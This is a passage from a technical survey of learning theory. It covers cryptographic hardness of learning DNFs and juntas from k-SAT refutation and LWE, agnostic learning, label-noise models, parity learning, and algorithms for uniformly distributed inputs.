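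Suppose first that some input x satisfies φ. Then x satisfies every block we kept, but it satisfies a replacement block only with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵗ, which is less than two in a million for k = 3 and t = 100. The rule "x satisfies this block" therefore almost certainly labels every string correctly. This rule is a small CNF with t clauses, each of which is true when the corresponding clause of the block contains a literal that x makes true. A learner for such CNFs will find a good hypothesis.

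If φ is random, every block consists of t random clauses whether we kept it or not, so the strings contain no information about the labels and no hypothesis can do better than guessing on new blocks. We output "unsatisfiable" when the learner's hypothesis fails the test, so an efficient learner gives an efficient refutation algorithm. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns a CNF with t clauses into a DNF with t terms, so the result holds for DNFs.

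In this construction, the clauses become the learner's data and the satisfying input becomes the hidden rule. A polynomial-time learner may need n¹⁰ examples or more, so we must assume refutation is hard even with that many clauses. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assumed that for every d there is some k for which no efficient algorithm refutes random k-SAT formulas with nᵈ clauses. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm learns DNFs if the number of terms grows faster than log n.

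The assumption allows k to depend on d because refutation becomes easier with more clauses. According to Li and colleagues, known algorithms refute random k-SAT in polynomial time once there are about n^(k/2) clauses. For d = 10, k must therefore be at least about 21, and each block must contain more than 2²¹ (about two million) clauses. The theorem rules out polynomial-time learning as n grows, but has little bearing on a DNF with a hundred terms.

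There is some evidence that n^(k/2) is a real barrier. Li and colleagues cite a proof that *sum-of-squares*, a very general method for refuting formulas, needs about that many clauses when each clause is a parity condition. But Gaussian elimination refutes random parity conditions on three variables with only 2n of them, so the barrier does not hold for all algorithms. The assumption about k-SAT therefore relies on the belief that ORs have no similar algebraic shortcut.

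An earlier assumption of this kind proved false. In 2014 Daniely, Nati Linial and Shalev-Shwartz assumed that refutation is hard for a wide range of constraints other than ORs, even with many more clauses than Feige had considered. They concluded that no efficient algorithm learns DNFs with any growing number of terms, or ANDs of any growing number of halfspaces. In 2015 Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer disproved the assumption by finding an efficient refutation algorithm. Their algorithm did not learn DNFs, so the conclusion could still be true, but the 2014 argument no longer supported it.

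Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz recovered most of it using only ordinary k-SAT. In 2021 Daniely and Gal Vardi recovered the rest by assuming that *local* pseudo-random generators exist, in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits, with outputs polynomially longer than their inputs. Known algorithms learn DNFs with a constant number of terms in polynomial time, but under this assumption no algorithm can do so if the number of terms grows, however slowly.

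Salil Vadhan proved in 2017 that efficient refutation also implies efficient learning. If an efficient algorithm can distinguish, for any list of inputs, labels that fit some rule in a class from labels produced by coin tosses, then the class is efficiently learnable. Every argument that a class is hard to learn is therefore also an argument that its labels are hard to tell from random ones.

### Juntas and noisy linear equations

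None of these assumptions is known to give hardness for small juntas or decision trees. In 2010 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson proved hardness for juntas on O(log n) variables, but under two assumptions they had introduced themselves. Servedio's 2025 survey still listed the question as open under standard assumptions. Vardi's *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, published in November 2026, answers it under an assumption widely used in cryptography. Vardi developed the results with AI tools, mainly GPT-6 Astra.

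The assumption is that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. A secret vector s has n entries, each a whole number from 0 to q − 1. Each sample consists of a random vector a and the number

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e mod q,

where e is a small random error. With q = 101 and s = (3, 5), for example, the vector (20, 7) gives 60 + 35 = 95, and an error of −2 makes b = 93. Gaussian elimination fails because it repeatedly adds and subtracts equations, so the errors accumulate until they hide the answer. The *decision* version asks only whether b comes from such an equation or is completely random.

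Vardi sets q = n², with errors of size about √n and roughly 2n log n samples (all logarithms are to base 2). There are two versions of the assumption:

- The stronger version states that no algorithm solves the decision problem in time 2^o(n), meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n.
- The weaker version states that, for one fixed β between ½ and 1, no algorithm solves it in time 2^O(n^β). A single value such as β = 0.51 is enough.

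An algorithm counts as solving the problem if its probabilities of answering "equation" in the two cases differ by more than 1/10. Both versions follow from the assumption that certain lattice problems are very hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers.

Let N be the number of input bits in the learning problem, as distinct from n, the number of unknowns in the equations. The theorem concerns juntas on κ of the N variables and decision trees with at most 2^κ leaves. The table shows how large κ must be, as a function of N, before polynomial-time learning becomes impossible.

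| Assumption about LWE | Size of κ that rules out polynomial-time learning |
|---|---|
| No algorithm in time 2^o(n) | anything that grows faster than log log N × log log log N |
| No algorithm in time 2^O(n^β) | at least a constant times (log N)^(1/β − 1) × (log log N)² |
| The same with β = 3/4 | at least a constant times (log N)^(1/3) × (log log N)² |
| The same with β = 2/3 | at least a constant times √(log N) × (log log N)² |

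All these thresholds are far below log N for large enough N, and they hold whatever form the hypothesis takes. Any constant greater than 0 will do. Ignoring constants, though, the threshold for β = 2/3 exceeds log N for all realistic values of N, and falls below it only when N is larger than 2^65,536.

Exhaustive search learns in polynomial time when κ is constant. Under the stronger assumption, this leaves only a narrow range undecided, where κ grows but no faster than log log N × log log log N. Vardi asks whether learning becomes hard as soon as κ grows at all.

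The theorem also bounds the running time. The best known algorithms take time N^O(κ). Under the stronger assumption, and for κ at most proportional to log N, no algorithm takes only

N^o(κ / (log κ × log log N)).

The known algorithms for juntas on log N variables and trees with N leaves have exponents of about log N, and the theorem rules out exponents that grow more slowly than log N/(log log N)². These algorithms are therefore nearly optimal if the assumption is true.

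### From equations to juntas

The proof uses Oded Regev's LWE-based cryptosystem. The public key is a list of LWE samples, and the private key is the secret vector s. To encrypt a single bit, Bob picks a random subset of the samples and adds them up, which gives a vector u and a number w. If the bit is 1, he also adds q/2, rounded down, to w. To decrypt, Alice subtracts u₁s₁ + … + uₙsₙ from w, which leaves the sum of the errors, plus the rounded q/2 if the bit is 1. For large n this sum of errors is less than q/8, so she can tell whether the result is closer to 0 or to q/2.

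As with RSA, anyone can use the public key to generate labelled examples of decryption. But decryption depends on all of u, so it is far from a junta. Vardi's solution, which resembles Kearns and Valiant's use of squares, divides u into blocks and replaces each with a table of that block's contribution to the sum for every possible block of the secret.

For example, if q = 5, s = (2, 1, 4, 3), u = (3, 1, 0, 2) and the blocks have length two, the first table lists 3a + b mod 5 for all 25 pairs (a, b), and the second lists 0a + 2b mod 5. Alice needs only the entry for (2, 1) in the first table, which is 2, and the entry for (4, 3) in the second, which is 1. She subtracts their sum, 3, from w. The values change from one message to the next, but Alice always reads the same two of the 50 positions, because they depend only on her key. Decryption is therefore a junta on a much longer input. To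 reduce the number of relevant bits further, Vardi rounds each entry, which is safe because decryption tolerates small errors.

Suppose an efficient algorithm learns such juntas. Given a list of samples that are either real LWE samples or completely random, we use the list as a public key, encrypt random bits, train the learner on the resulting examples, and have it predict one more encrypted bit. With ε = δ = 0.1, the prediction is right with probability about 0.81 or more if the samples are real, but only about half the time if they are random, because the encrypted messages then contain almost no information about the bits. This difference in accuracy lets us distinguish real samples from random ones, which solves the decision problem.

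Longer blocks mean fewer relevant entries but much larger tables. With n = 1,000 and blocks of five, decryption reads 200 entries, but each table has q⁵ = 10³⁰ entries, or about 2^(0.1n). The theorem therefore needs LWE to be hard for algorithms that take much longer than polynomial time. When N is about 2^(cn) for a small constant c, decryption reads a number of entries proportional to log n, and each entry takes about log log n bits. Since log N is proportional to n, the total number of bits is about log log N × log log log N, which is the threshold in the table.

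Every κ-junta is a DNF with at most 2^κ terms of at most κ literals each, so the same bounds hold for such DNFs. Vardi notes that this appears to be the first result to derive the hardness of learning polynomial-size DNFs from LWE. The bounds also apply to polynomial threshold functions and modulo-2 polynomials of degree κ. Linear programming learns the threshold functions and Gaussian elimination learns the modulo-2 polynomials, both in time N^O(κ), so under the stronger assumption no other method can be much faster.

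### The assumptions in December 2026

AI systems had overturned several long-standing conjectures by the end of 2026, and of these assumptions, those about RSA and factoring had become the least certain. Rumours that RSA had been broken circulated in late November, but Martin (2026) reported on December 1, in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, that they were false. In a joint statement on December 5, however, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes. They supported the US government's call for a faster move to *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to replace RSA and other schemes and, according to the statement, do not share the weaknesses.

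A weakness in RSA would affect the learning results only if it led to a polynomial-time attack. In theory, quantum computers can carry out such an attack using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, which factors numbers in polynomial time, so Kearns and Valiant's argument applies only to learners on ordinary computers. The classes they studied would probably remain hard to learn even if RSA failed completely. A junta on log N variables has a formula of polynomial size, a constant-depth threshold circuit, and an automaton that stores the relevant bits as it reads them. Vardi's theorem therefore gives hardness for all three classes under either LWE assumption.

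LWE itself has also been attacked, but so far only in special forms. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some *structured* versions, whose equations follow an algebraic pattern that makes cryptography more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better attack on the mainstream unstructured systems, with or without a quantum computer. Vardi's equations are unstructured because their coefficients are completely random.

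The size of the errors also matters. Lin and Vasudevan (2026), in *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*, solve LWE in time 2^O(n/log log n) when the errors are smaller than every fixed power of n. Their result does not cover errors as large as √n. An algorithm that took 2^(n/log log n) time for errors of that size would contradict the stronger assumption but not the weaker one. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) points out that subexponential algorithms for small errors have a long history.

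Li and colleagues' list from September 2026 contains no polynomial-time algorithm that refutes random k-SAT formulas with substantially fewer than n^(k/2) clauses. The disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis does not undermine the assumption that refuting such formulas is hard, because that assumption concerns only polynomial-time algorithms.

| Class that is hard to learn | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
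|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-size circuits | One-way functions exist | Not refuted; would fail if P = NP |
| Polynomial-size formulas, finite automata, constant-depth threshold circuits | RSA is secure, or factoring is hard | Uncertain after the statement of December 5; false for quantum computers |
| The same three classes | Either version of Vardi's LWE assumption | Not refuted |
| ANDs of nᶜ halfspaces | LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm | Not refuted for unstructured equations |
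| DNFs with more than about log n terms | Random k-SAT with nᵈ clauses is hard to refute for large enough k | Not refuted |
| DNFs with any growing number of terms | The 2014 assumption about random constraints | Refuted in 2015 |
| The same DNFs | Local pseudo-random generators with polynomially longer outputs exist | Not refuted |
| Juntas on more than about log log N × log log log N variables | LWE takes more than 2^o(n) time | Not refuted for errors of size √n |
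| Juntas on about (log N)^(1/β − 1) × (log log N)² variables | LWE takes more than 2^O(n^β) time for one β above ½ | Not refuted |
| k-juntas, in the sense that learning takes n^Ω(k) time | The exponential-time hypothesis | Refuted in October 2026 |

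## What happens when no rule in the class is exactly right

The running times and hardness results so far assume realisability, which real data rarely satisfy. In the papaya example, even the best rectangle could be wrong about one papaya in ten.

*Agnostic learning* drops the assumption and sets a different goal. Let OPT be the smallest error of any rule in the class C. An algorithm agnostically learns C if, for every joint distribution of inputs and labels, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis h with

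error(h) ≤ OPT + ε.

For the papayas OPT is 0.1, so with ε = 0.05 the learner may be wrong about at most 15% of them. Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie introduced this model, called agnostic learning, in the early 1990s. As Servedio explains, they chose the name because the designer of a learning algorithm may know nothing about the target function. C is now only a standard of comparison, and the hypothesis need not belong to it. If OPT is 0.45, a learner can meet the definition and still be wrong nearly half the time. If OPT is 0, the definition becomes the ordinary PAC definition, so every agnostic learner is also a PAC learner.

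### The price in data

The obvious method is to output the rule in C that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. It works whenever every rule's error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error rate. The chosen rule's sample error is no higher than the best rule's, and each of these two estimates is off by at most ε/2, so the chosen rule's true error exceeds the best rule's by at most ε.

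For a single rule and m examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε/2 by 2exp(−mε²/2). Adding this up over all the rules, as in the realisable case, shows that

m ≥ 2 ln(2|C|/δ) / ε²

examples are enough. For conjunctions on 20 bits with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 5,100 examples, compared with 250 under realisability. (Sutherland gives a slightly tighter bound, of about 5,000.) At ε = 0.01 the two figures are about 513,000 and 2,500.

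The bound contains 1/ε² instead of 1/ε because a single mistake no longer disqualifies a rule. Under realisability, a rule with error 0.1 will probably make a mistake within the first few dozen examples, and the learner can then discard it. In the agnostic case even the best rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare how often rules make them. Suppose the label of some input is 1 with probability either 0.55 or 0.45, and the learner must find out which. A majority vote over about 270 sightings of that input gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.505 and 0.495, the difference is ten times smaller and the learner needs about 27,000 sightings, a hundred times as many.

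Every learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to d/ε² in the worst case. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) uses a standard construction to show this, in which the label of each input equals a hidden bit with probability ½ + γ. Guessing the hidden bit wrong raises the learner's error on that input from ½ − γ to ½ + γ. If the class shatters d equally likely inputs, the learner must see each one about 1/γ² times to guess its bit reliably, which takes about d/γ² examples in all. With many fewer, it will guess a constant fraction of the bits wrong, and its error will exceed OPT by a constant times γ. Setting γ to a suitable multiple of ε gives the lower bound.

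Choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the sample matches this bound. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* restates the known result that a sample of order d/ε² is enough to estimate the errors of all the rules in a class of VC dimension d at once. This sample size does not include the logarithmic factor that some learners need in the realisable case. Dropping realisability increases the required sample size less when the best rule is nearly perfect, because a frequency close to 0 varies less from sample to sample than one close to ½.

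### Turning a realisable learner into an agnostic one

If a class of yes/no rules is learnable under the realisability assumption, it is still learnable without it. Sutherland proves that a class of yes/no rules is agnostically learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable, since both are true exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

In 2022 Max Hopkins, Daniel Kane, Shachar Lovett and Gaurav Mahajan found a more direct explanation, which converts any realisable learner into an agnostic one:

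1. Draw a sample of inputs and ignore their labels.
2. For each way that some rule in C could label these inputs, run the realisable learner on the inputs with those labels, and keep its hypothesis.
3. Draw a fresh sample with the real labels, and output whichever hypothesis makes the fewest mistakes on it.

The labels in step 2 always come from a rule in C, so the learner's guarantee applies even if no rule in C fits the real labels. One of the labellings comes from the best rule in C. On that run, the learner probably outputs a hypothesis that disagrees with the best rule on at most a fraction ε/2 of inputs, so its error on the real labels is at most OPT + ε/2. Choosing among the hypotheses in step 3 adds at most another ε/2 to the error, and the number of examples needed to choose grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

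The argument does not use the VC dimension, so it also works where the VC dimension does not determine what is learnable, for example when the inputs are known to come from one of a few distributions.

The reduction does not limit computing time. Elimination learns a conjunction on 20 bits in a fraction of a second, but step 2 may run it once for each of the 3.5 billion conjunctions.

### The price in computing time

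A single wrong label can make the elimination algorithm fail. If the target is x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ and an input starting with 000 is mislabelled as 1, the algorithm removes all three target literals and never restores them.

Kearns, Schapire and Sellie showed that an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions would give an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, which nobody has found. Suppose the target is a DNF with ten terms and half of the examples are positive. Every positive example satisfies at least one term, so some term is true on at least a tenth of the positive examples. That term is never true on a negative example, so if it is used alone as a rule, it is wrong only on the positive examples it misses, and its error is at most 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

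The term is a conjunction, so OPT for the class of conjunctions is at most 0.45. An agnostic learner with ε = 0.025 therefore outputs a hypothesis with error at most 0.475. This is only slightly better than guessing, but it holds for every distribution in which the two labels are equally common. (If one label is clearly more common, always predicting it already beats guessing.) Boosting combines these weak hypotheses into an accurate one. With s terms instead of ten, the advantage over guessing is about 1/(4s), which is enough for boosting in polynomial time. The assumptions that make DNFs hard to learn therefore also make conjunctions hard to learn agnostically.

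According to Servedio, the best known agnostic algorithm for conjunctions takes time n^O(√(n log(1/ε))). It requires a closer polynomial approximation than algorithms based on sign degree, which need only a polynomial with the right sign on every input. Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio require some polynomial of degree d to be within ε of the rule's value, 0 or 1, on every input. The learner uses linear programming to find the polynomial p of degree d with the smallest average distance from the labels, |p(x) − y|, in time polynomial in nᵈ. Since some polynomial is within ε of the best rule, this average is at most about OPT + ε.

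The learner turns p into a yes/no rule by comparing p(x) with a threshold between 0 and 1. If p(x) = 0.3 and the label y is 0, a threshold chosen uniformly at random gives the wrong answer with probability 0.3, which equals the distance |p(x) − y|. The error averaged over thresholds is therefore no more than the average distance, and at least one threshold has an error no higher than that average. A conjunction has sign degree 1, but a polynomial that approximates its values on every input needs degree about √n, and the running time depends on this larger degree.

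Every conjunction is a halfspace, so a learner that does nearly as well as the best halfspace also does nearly as well as the best conjunction. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) notes that agnostic learning of halfspaces is therefore, like agnostic learning of conjunctions, at least as hard as learning DNFs. The problem is NP-hard if the hypothesis must itself be a halfspace.

Amit Daniely proved a much stronger result in 2016. Under an assumption about random parity conditions, no efficient algorithm can find a rule of any kind whose error is below ½ by even an inverse polynomial in n, even if some halfspace is right on 99% of examples. The same holds for any fixed fraction below 1. When the fraction is exactly 1, linear programming finds an accurate halfspace in polynomial time. The assumption has to allow for a few violated conditions, because Gaussian elimination can tell random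 parity conditions from ones that can all hold at once.

*Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) lists several proofs that even doing better than random guessing is hard, including a 2023 proof by Stefan Tiegel, who assumed the worst-case hardness of lattice problems instead. All of these proofs apply to learners that must work for every distribution.

### Random label noise

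In these hard cases, the wrong labels can follow a pattern designed to mislead the learner, which does far more damage than random mistakes. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed a model in 1988 in which a target in the class labels every example and each label is then flipped with probability η, independently of everything else. The learner must still find a rule that differs from the target on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Angluin and Laird gave an efficient algorithm for conjunctions at any noise rate below ½.

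Kearns later found a general method for learning from noisy labels. In his *statistical query* model, the learner specifies a property of labelled examples and receives the probability that an example has it, correct to within a tolerance τ. The learner sees no individual examples. Any algorithm that can learn from these probabilities can also learn from noisy labels, because we can correct a probability for noise without knowing which labels are wrong.

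Let A be a property of the input, such as "x₃ = 0". The noise does not affect how often A occurs. An example with property A shows the label 1 either because its true label is 1 and the noise left it alone, or because its true label is 0 and the noise flipped it. Hence

Pr[A and label 1] = (1 − 2η) × Pr[A and f(x) = 1] + η × Pr[A].

Suppose η = 0.2, half of all inputs have property A, and 16% of examples have both A and the label 1. The true probability that A holds and f(x) = 1 is then (0.16 − 0.2 × 0.5)/0.6 = 0.1. Dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies any error in the estimates, so the learner needs more data as η approaches ½. For a given precision, it needs about 25 times as many examples at η = 0.4 as with noise-free labels, and about 2,500 times as many at η = 0.49. Some increase of this kind is unavoidable, because at η = ½ the labels contain no information about f.

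Elimination is easy to rewrite for statistical queries. For each of the 2n literals, the learner asks for the probability that the literal is false while the target is 1. It sets the tolerance τ to ε/(4n) and keeps every literal for which the answer is at most τ. The true probability is 0 for a literal in the target, so the learner never discards one. Each extra literal it keeps makes the hypothesis wrongly reject at most a fraction ε/(2n) of inputs. There are at most 2n literals, so the total error is at most ε. For 20 bits and ε = 0.1, the learner needs each of the 40 probabilities to within 0.00125.

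Most of the standard algorithms have a version that tolerates random mistakes in the labels. Avrim Blum and colleagues found one for halfspaces, and it extends to every class of low sign degree. A halfspace learner can therefore tolerate random mistakes in 40% of the labels, but probably no efficient algorithm can tolerate mistakes in even 1% of them if they fall in an unfavourable pattern.

### Why parity does not survive

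Parities are the main exception. Gaussian elimination finds the hidden set of variables by adding equations, and it has no way to average out a mistake. Suppose the target on three bits is x₁, and three examples give these equations modulo 2:

| Input | Equation | Correct label | Label with one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | a₁ + a₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | a₂ + a₃ | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | a₁ + a₂ + a₃ | 1 | 0 |

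With the correct labels, adding the first and third equations gives a₃ = 0. The second then gives a₂ = 0 and the first gives a₁ = 1, so the answer is x₁. With the mistake, the same steps give a₃ = 1, a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 0. The answer is now x₂ ⊕ x₃, which has every coefficient wrong and disagrees with the target on half of all inputs. The learner cannot detect the mistake from these three equations, because they have a solution whatever their labels are.

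More examples would reveal a contradiction, but not which labels are wrong. The learner could keep drawing fresh sets of n equations until it got one without mistakes, checking each solution on further examples. With η = 0.1, about one set in 38,000 is free of mistakes when n = 100, and about one in 10⁴⁶ when n = 1,000.

Kearns proved, without any unproved assumption, that no efficient statistical query algorithm learns parities. If the inputs are uniform, any two different parities agree on exactly half of them. So for any query, the answer that random coin-toss labels would give is within the query's tolerance τ of the correct answer for all but at most 1/(4τ²) parities. With τ = 0.001, each answer rules out at most 250,000 candidates. There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities on 100 bits, so the learner may need about 5 × 10²⁴ queries.

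An algorithm that sees individual examples can do somewhat better. The best known, by Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes time 2^O(n/log n) for any constant noise rate below ½. It adds equations together but keeps the number of additions small. With 100 bits, for example, it can split each input into five blocks of 20, then add pairs of examples that agree on the first block so that this block cancels. It repeats this for the next three blocks, after which each equation contains only the last 20 unknowns and is the sum of 16 original equations. At η = 0.1, such a sum is right about 51.4% of the time, and roughly 100,000 of them are enough to identify the 20 unknowns. Finding the pairs takes millions of examples because a block of 20 bits has about a million possible values.

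Longer blocks mean fewer additions but require exponentially more examples. The best compromise uses blocks of about 2n/log₂ n bits, which gives the running time.

Servedio's survey still gave this bound as the best known in November 2025. The 2026 paper *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* bases a hardness proof on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Hu's 2026 paper *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* gives an algorithm that solves some versions of learning with errors, the similar problem with a larger modulus, in time 2^Θ(n/log log n) with barely more than n samples. But the modulus in those versions grows with n, so the algorithm does not apply to parity.

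### Malicious noise

Valiant considered a harsher kind of noise in 1985. With probability η, an adversary who knows the target, the distribution and the learning algorithm replaces an example with any input and label the adversary chooses. The learner must still output a rule with error at most ε on genuine examples.

Kearns and Ming Li showed that when an adversary chooses a fraction η of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless η is roughly as small as ε, however much data and computing time it has. Suppose two rules in the class agree on an input u, which has probability 0.9, and disagree on an input v, which has probability 0.1. Let η be 1/11. Out of 1,100 examples, about 1,000 are then genuine, and about 100 of these show v with its correct label. The adversary uses its 100 or so examples to show v with the wrong label. The learner therefore sees v about equally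 often with each label, and would see the same if the other rule were the target. Whichever label it predicts for v is wrong for one of the two targets, giving an error of at least 0.1 for that target.

In general, no learner can guarantee an error of ε or less once η exceeds ε/(1 + ε), which is about 9% for ε = 0.1. Servedio's survey gives the limit as 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or about 17%. The same argument leads to this higher limit if the hypothesis may toss a coin on v, since it is then wrong on v only half the time.

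With unlimited computing time, a learner for a finite class can tolerate a rate of corrupted examples proportional to ε. For efficient learners, Kearns and Li gave a general method that tolerates a rate of about (ln s)/s, where s is the number of examples an ordinary learner needs. For s = 250 this rate is 2.2%, and about one in 270 samples of that size contains no corrupted examples. Running the learner on a few hundred samples or more will probably produce at least one good hypothesis, which the learner can identify with a further test. Servedio reports that improving on this rate for arbitrary distributions seems quite hard.

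### Halfspaces on uniform inputs

Much of the difficulty comes from the requirement to handle every distribution. If the inputs are uniform on n bits, a polynomial whose degree depends only on ε approximates any halfspace well on average, although it may be far off on some inputs. Polynomial regression needs only this weaker kind of approximation. *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, in which Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio introduced the method, therefore gives an agnostic learner that runs in time n^poly(1/ε), which is polynomial in n for every fixed ε but grows quickly as ε shrinks. The learner outputs a thresholded polynomial instead of a halfspace.

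Neeman (2026), in *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces*, improved on both points in November 2026. The new algorithm outputs a halfspace with error at most OPT + ε in time

poly(n) + 2^poly(1/ε).

Doubling the number of attributes multiplies the older running time by 2^poly(1/ε), but it multiplies the first term of the new running time by a constant that does not depend on ε and leaves the second term unchanged. The algorithm uses membership queries, but Neeman also combined it with boosting to get a learner that needs only random examples and still outputs a halfspace. This learner runs in time n^poly(1/ε), like the older one, plus a term that depends only on ε. Before this, no proper agnostic learner using random examples on n-bit inputs was known to run in time 2^o(n) for every fixed ε.

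An agnostic halfspace learner that sees only random examples probably cannot run in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε, because it could then solve noisy parity. The halfspace "at least 51 of these 101 bits are ones" agrees with the parity of the same bits on about 54% of inputs, so the learner will do better than guessing on noisy parity labels if ε is small enough. We can test whether a variable belongs to the hidden set by replacing it with a random bit in every example. If it belongs, the labels become independent of the inputs and the learner can only guess; otherwise, the learner still beats guessing. Repeating this for each variable reveals the whole set. With k hidden variables, the halfspace's advantage over guessing shrinks only like 1/√k, so ε never has to be smaller than an inverse polynomial in n.

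The corresponding results for Gaussian inputs, whose attributes are independent and normally distributed, came earlier. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), a proper learner with queries runs in time poly(n/ε) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶). If the constant in the exponent is taken as 1, the second term is 10^1,000,000 at ε = 0.1, so the gain is theoretical. For learners without queries, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) nearly matches the best improper running time. It also reports a general belief, based on lower bounds for statistical queries, that every such learner needs at least n^Ω(1/ε²) time.

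A weaker error guarantee allows much faster algorithms. Daniely's *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (2014) gives an algorithm for inputs uniform on a sphere and halfspaces whose boundary passes through its centre. For any fixed γ above 0, it achieves an error of (1 + γ) × OPT + ε in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. With γ = 0.1 and OPT = 0.05, the error is at most 0.055 + ε. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) covers uniform n-bit inputs and allows an adversary to corrupt a fraction η of the examples, inputs as well as labels. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time and has error at most ε plus a fixed power of η. That guarantee is weaker than OPT + ε because the power may be less than 1. If it were ½, corrupting 1% of the examples could add 10 percentage points to the error.

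## How the boundary moves when the learner gets more information

The best known distribution-free algorithm for learning DNF formulas with polynomially many terms takes time 2^Õ(n^(1/3)). If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the time for a fixed error falls to n^O(log n). If the learner can also request labels for inputs it chooses, the time becomes polynomial. The concept class is the same in all three cases, so learnability also depends on the input distribution and on whether the learner can choose which inputs are labelled.

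### Why long terms hardly matter on uniform inputs

A term with t literals is true on a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of all inputs. If we delete every term with 17 or more literals from a DNF with 1,000 terms, each deleted term was true on at most one input in 131,072, so the shorter formula disagrees with the original on less than 0.8% of inputs. The target is therefore close to a 16-DNF under the uniform distribution, however many variables there are. The approximation can be very poor under an arbitrary distribution, because half of the probability may lie on inputs that satisfy a single term of 50 literals.

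In 1990 Karsten Verbeurgt used the fact that a uniform random example rarely satisfies a long term to learn DNFs from polynomially many uniform examples in time n^O(log(n/ε)). The learner considers only terms up to a certain length, set high enough that its sample probably contains no input satisfying a longer term of the target. It lists all such terms that are false on every negative example, then repeatedly picks the one that is true on the most positive examples not yet covered. With m examples, this greedy choice uses at most about ln m times as many terms as the target, so the hypothesis is short enough for Occam's razor to apply.

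### Correlations with small parities

Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan found a more general method in 1989. It is easiest to describe if we write bits and labels as +1 and −1, so that the parity of a set of bits is their product. Every function is then a sum of parities with suitable coefficients. The majority of three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

On uniform inputs, two different parities agree half the time, so each coefficient is the average of the label times the parity. The majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so its coefficient on x₁ is 6/8 − 2/8 = ½. For any yes/no function, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1.

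The *low-degree algorithm* works as follows:

1. For every set of at most r variables, estimate the average of the label times the parity of that set.
2. Use these averages as coefficients of a polynomial p.
3. Predict the sign of p(x).

Where p has the wrong sign, it differs from the label by at least 1, so the error is at most the average of (p(x) − f(x))², which equals the sum of the squares of the omitted coefficients plus a small estimation error. For the majority of three bits and r = 1, this bound is ¼, but the actual error is 0, because the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is always the majority. With 100 variables and r = 3, the algorithm computes 166,751 averages, all from the same sample. In general it takes time n^O(r).

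Linial, Mansour and Nisan showed that constant-depth circuits have almost all of their squared coefficients on small parities. They used the fact, known as Johan Håstad's *switching lemma*, that fixing most of the input bits at random almost always turns a DNF with short terms into a shallow decision tree in the remaining bits. This tree can be rewritten as a CNF with short clauses, whose ANDs merge with the ANDs in the next layer, so the circuit loses a layer. After a few repetitions only a shallow tree is left, and it has no correlation with any parity of more variables than its depth. A large parity is still a parity of its free bits after the same steps, so the original circuit can have only a weak correlation with it.

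For circuits of depth d, r only needs to be a power of log(n/ε), with an exponent that depends on d. The resulting running time is quasi-polynomial.

The method does not help with juntas in general. The parity of k bits has a single nonzero coefficient, on the whole set of k bits, so the algorithm finds nothing until r reaches k. Polynomial-size DNFs and decision trees can compute every junta on log n bits. As Servedio points out, a polynomial-time learner for either class would therefore have to learn these juntas in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do from random examples.

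Monotone juntas are much easier to learn because the coefficient of a single bit equals the fraction of inputs on which flipping that bit changes the output. For a relevant bit, this fraction is at least 2^(1−k), or 1/512 for k = 10, so a few million examples are enough to identify all the relevant bits.

Uniform inputs also make monotone functions in general easier to learn. Under arbitrary distributions, a monotone marking rule for an exam with 100 questions can require 3 × 10²⁸ examples. On uniform inputs, Ryan O'Donnell and Karl Wimmer gave a polynomial-time algorithm with error ½ − Ω(log n/√n), which is slightly better than guessing and the best that any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve. The low-degree algorithm reaches error ε in time n^O(√n/ε), which is also close to optimal. This gap between weak and accurate learning cannot exist in the distribution-free model, because boosting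 turns a weak learner into an accurate one. Boosting does not close the gap on uniform inputs because it reweights the examples after each round, so later rounds need a learner that works on non-uniform inputs.

### Correlated attributes

In a zoo, animals with trunks tend to have big ears. When attributes depend on one another like this, the parities are correlated too, so estimating their coefficients separately no longer gives the best polynomial.

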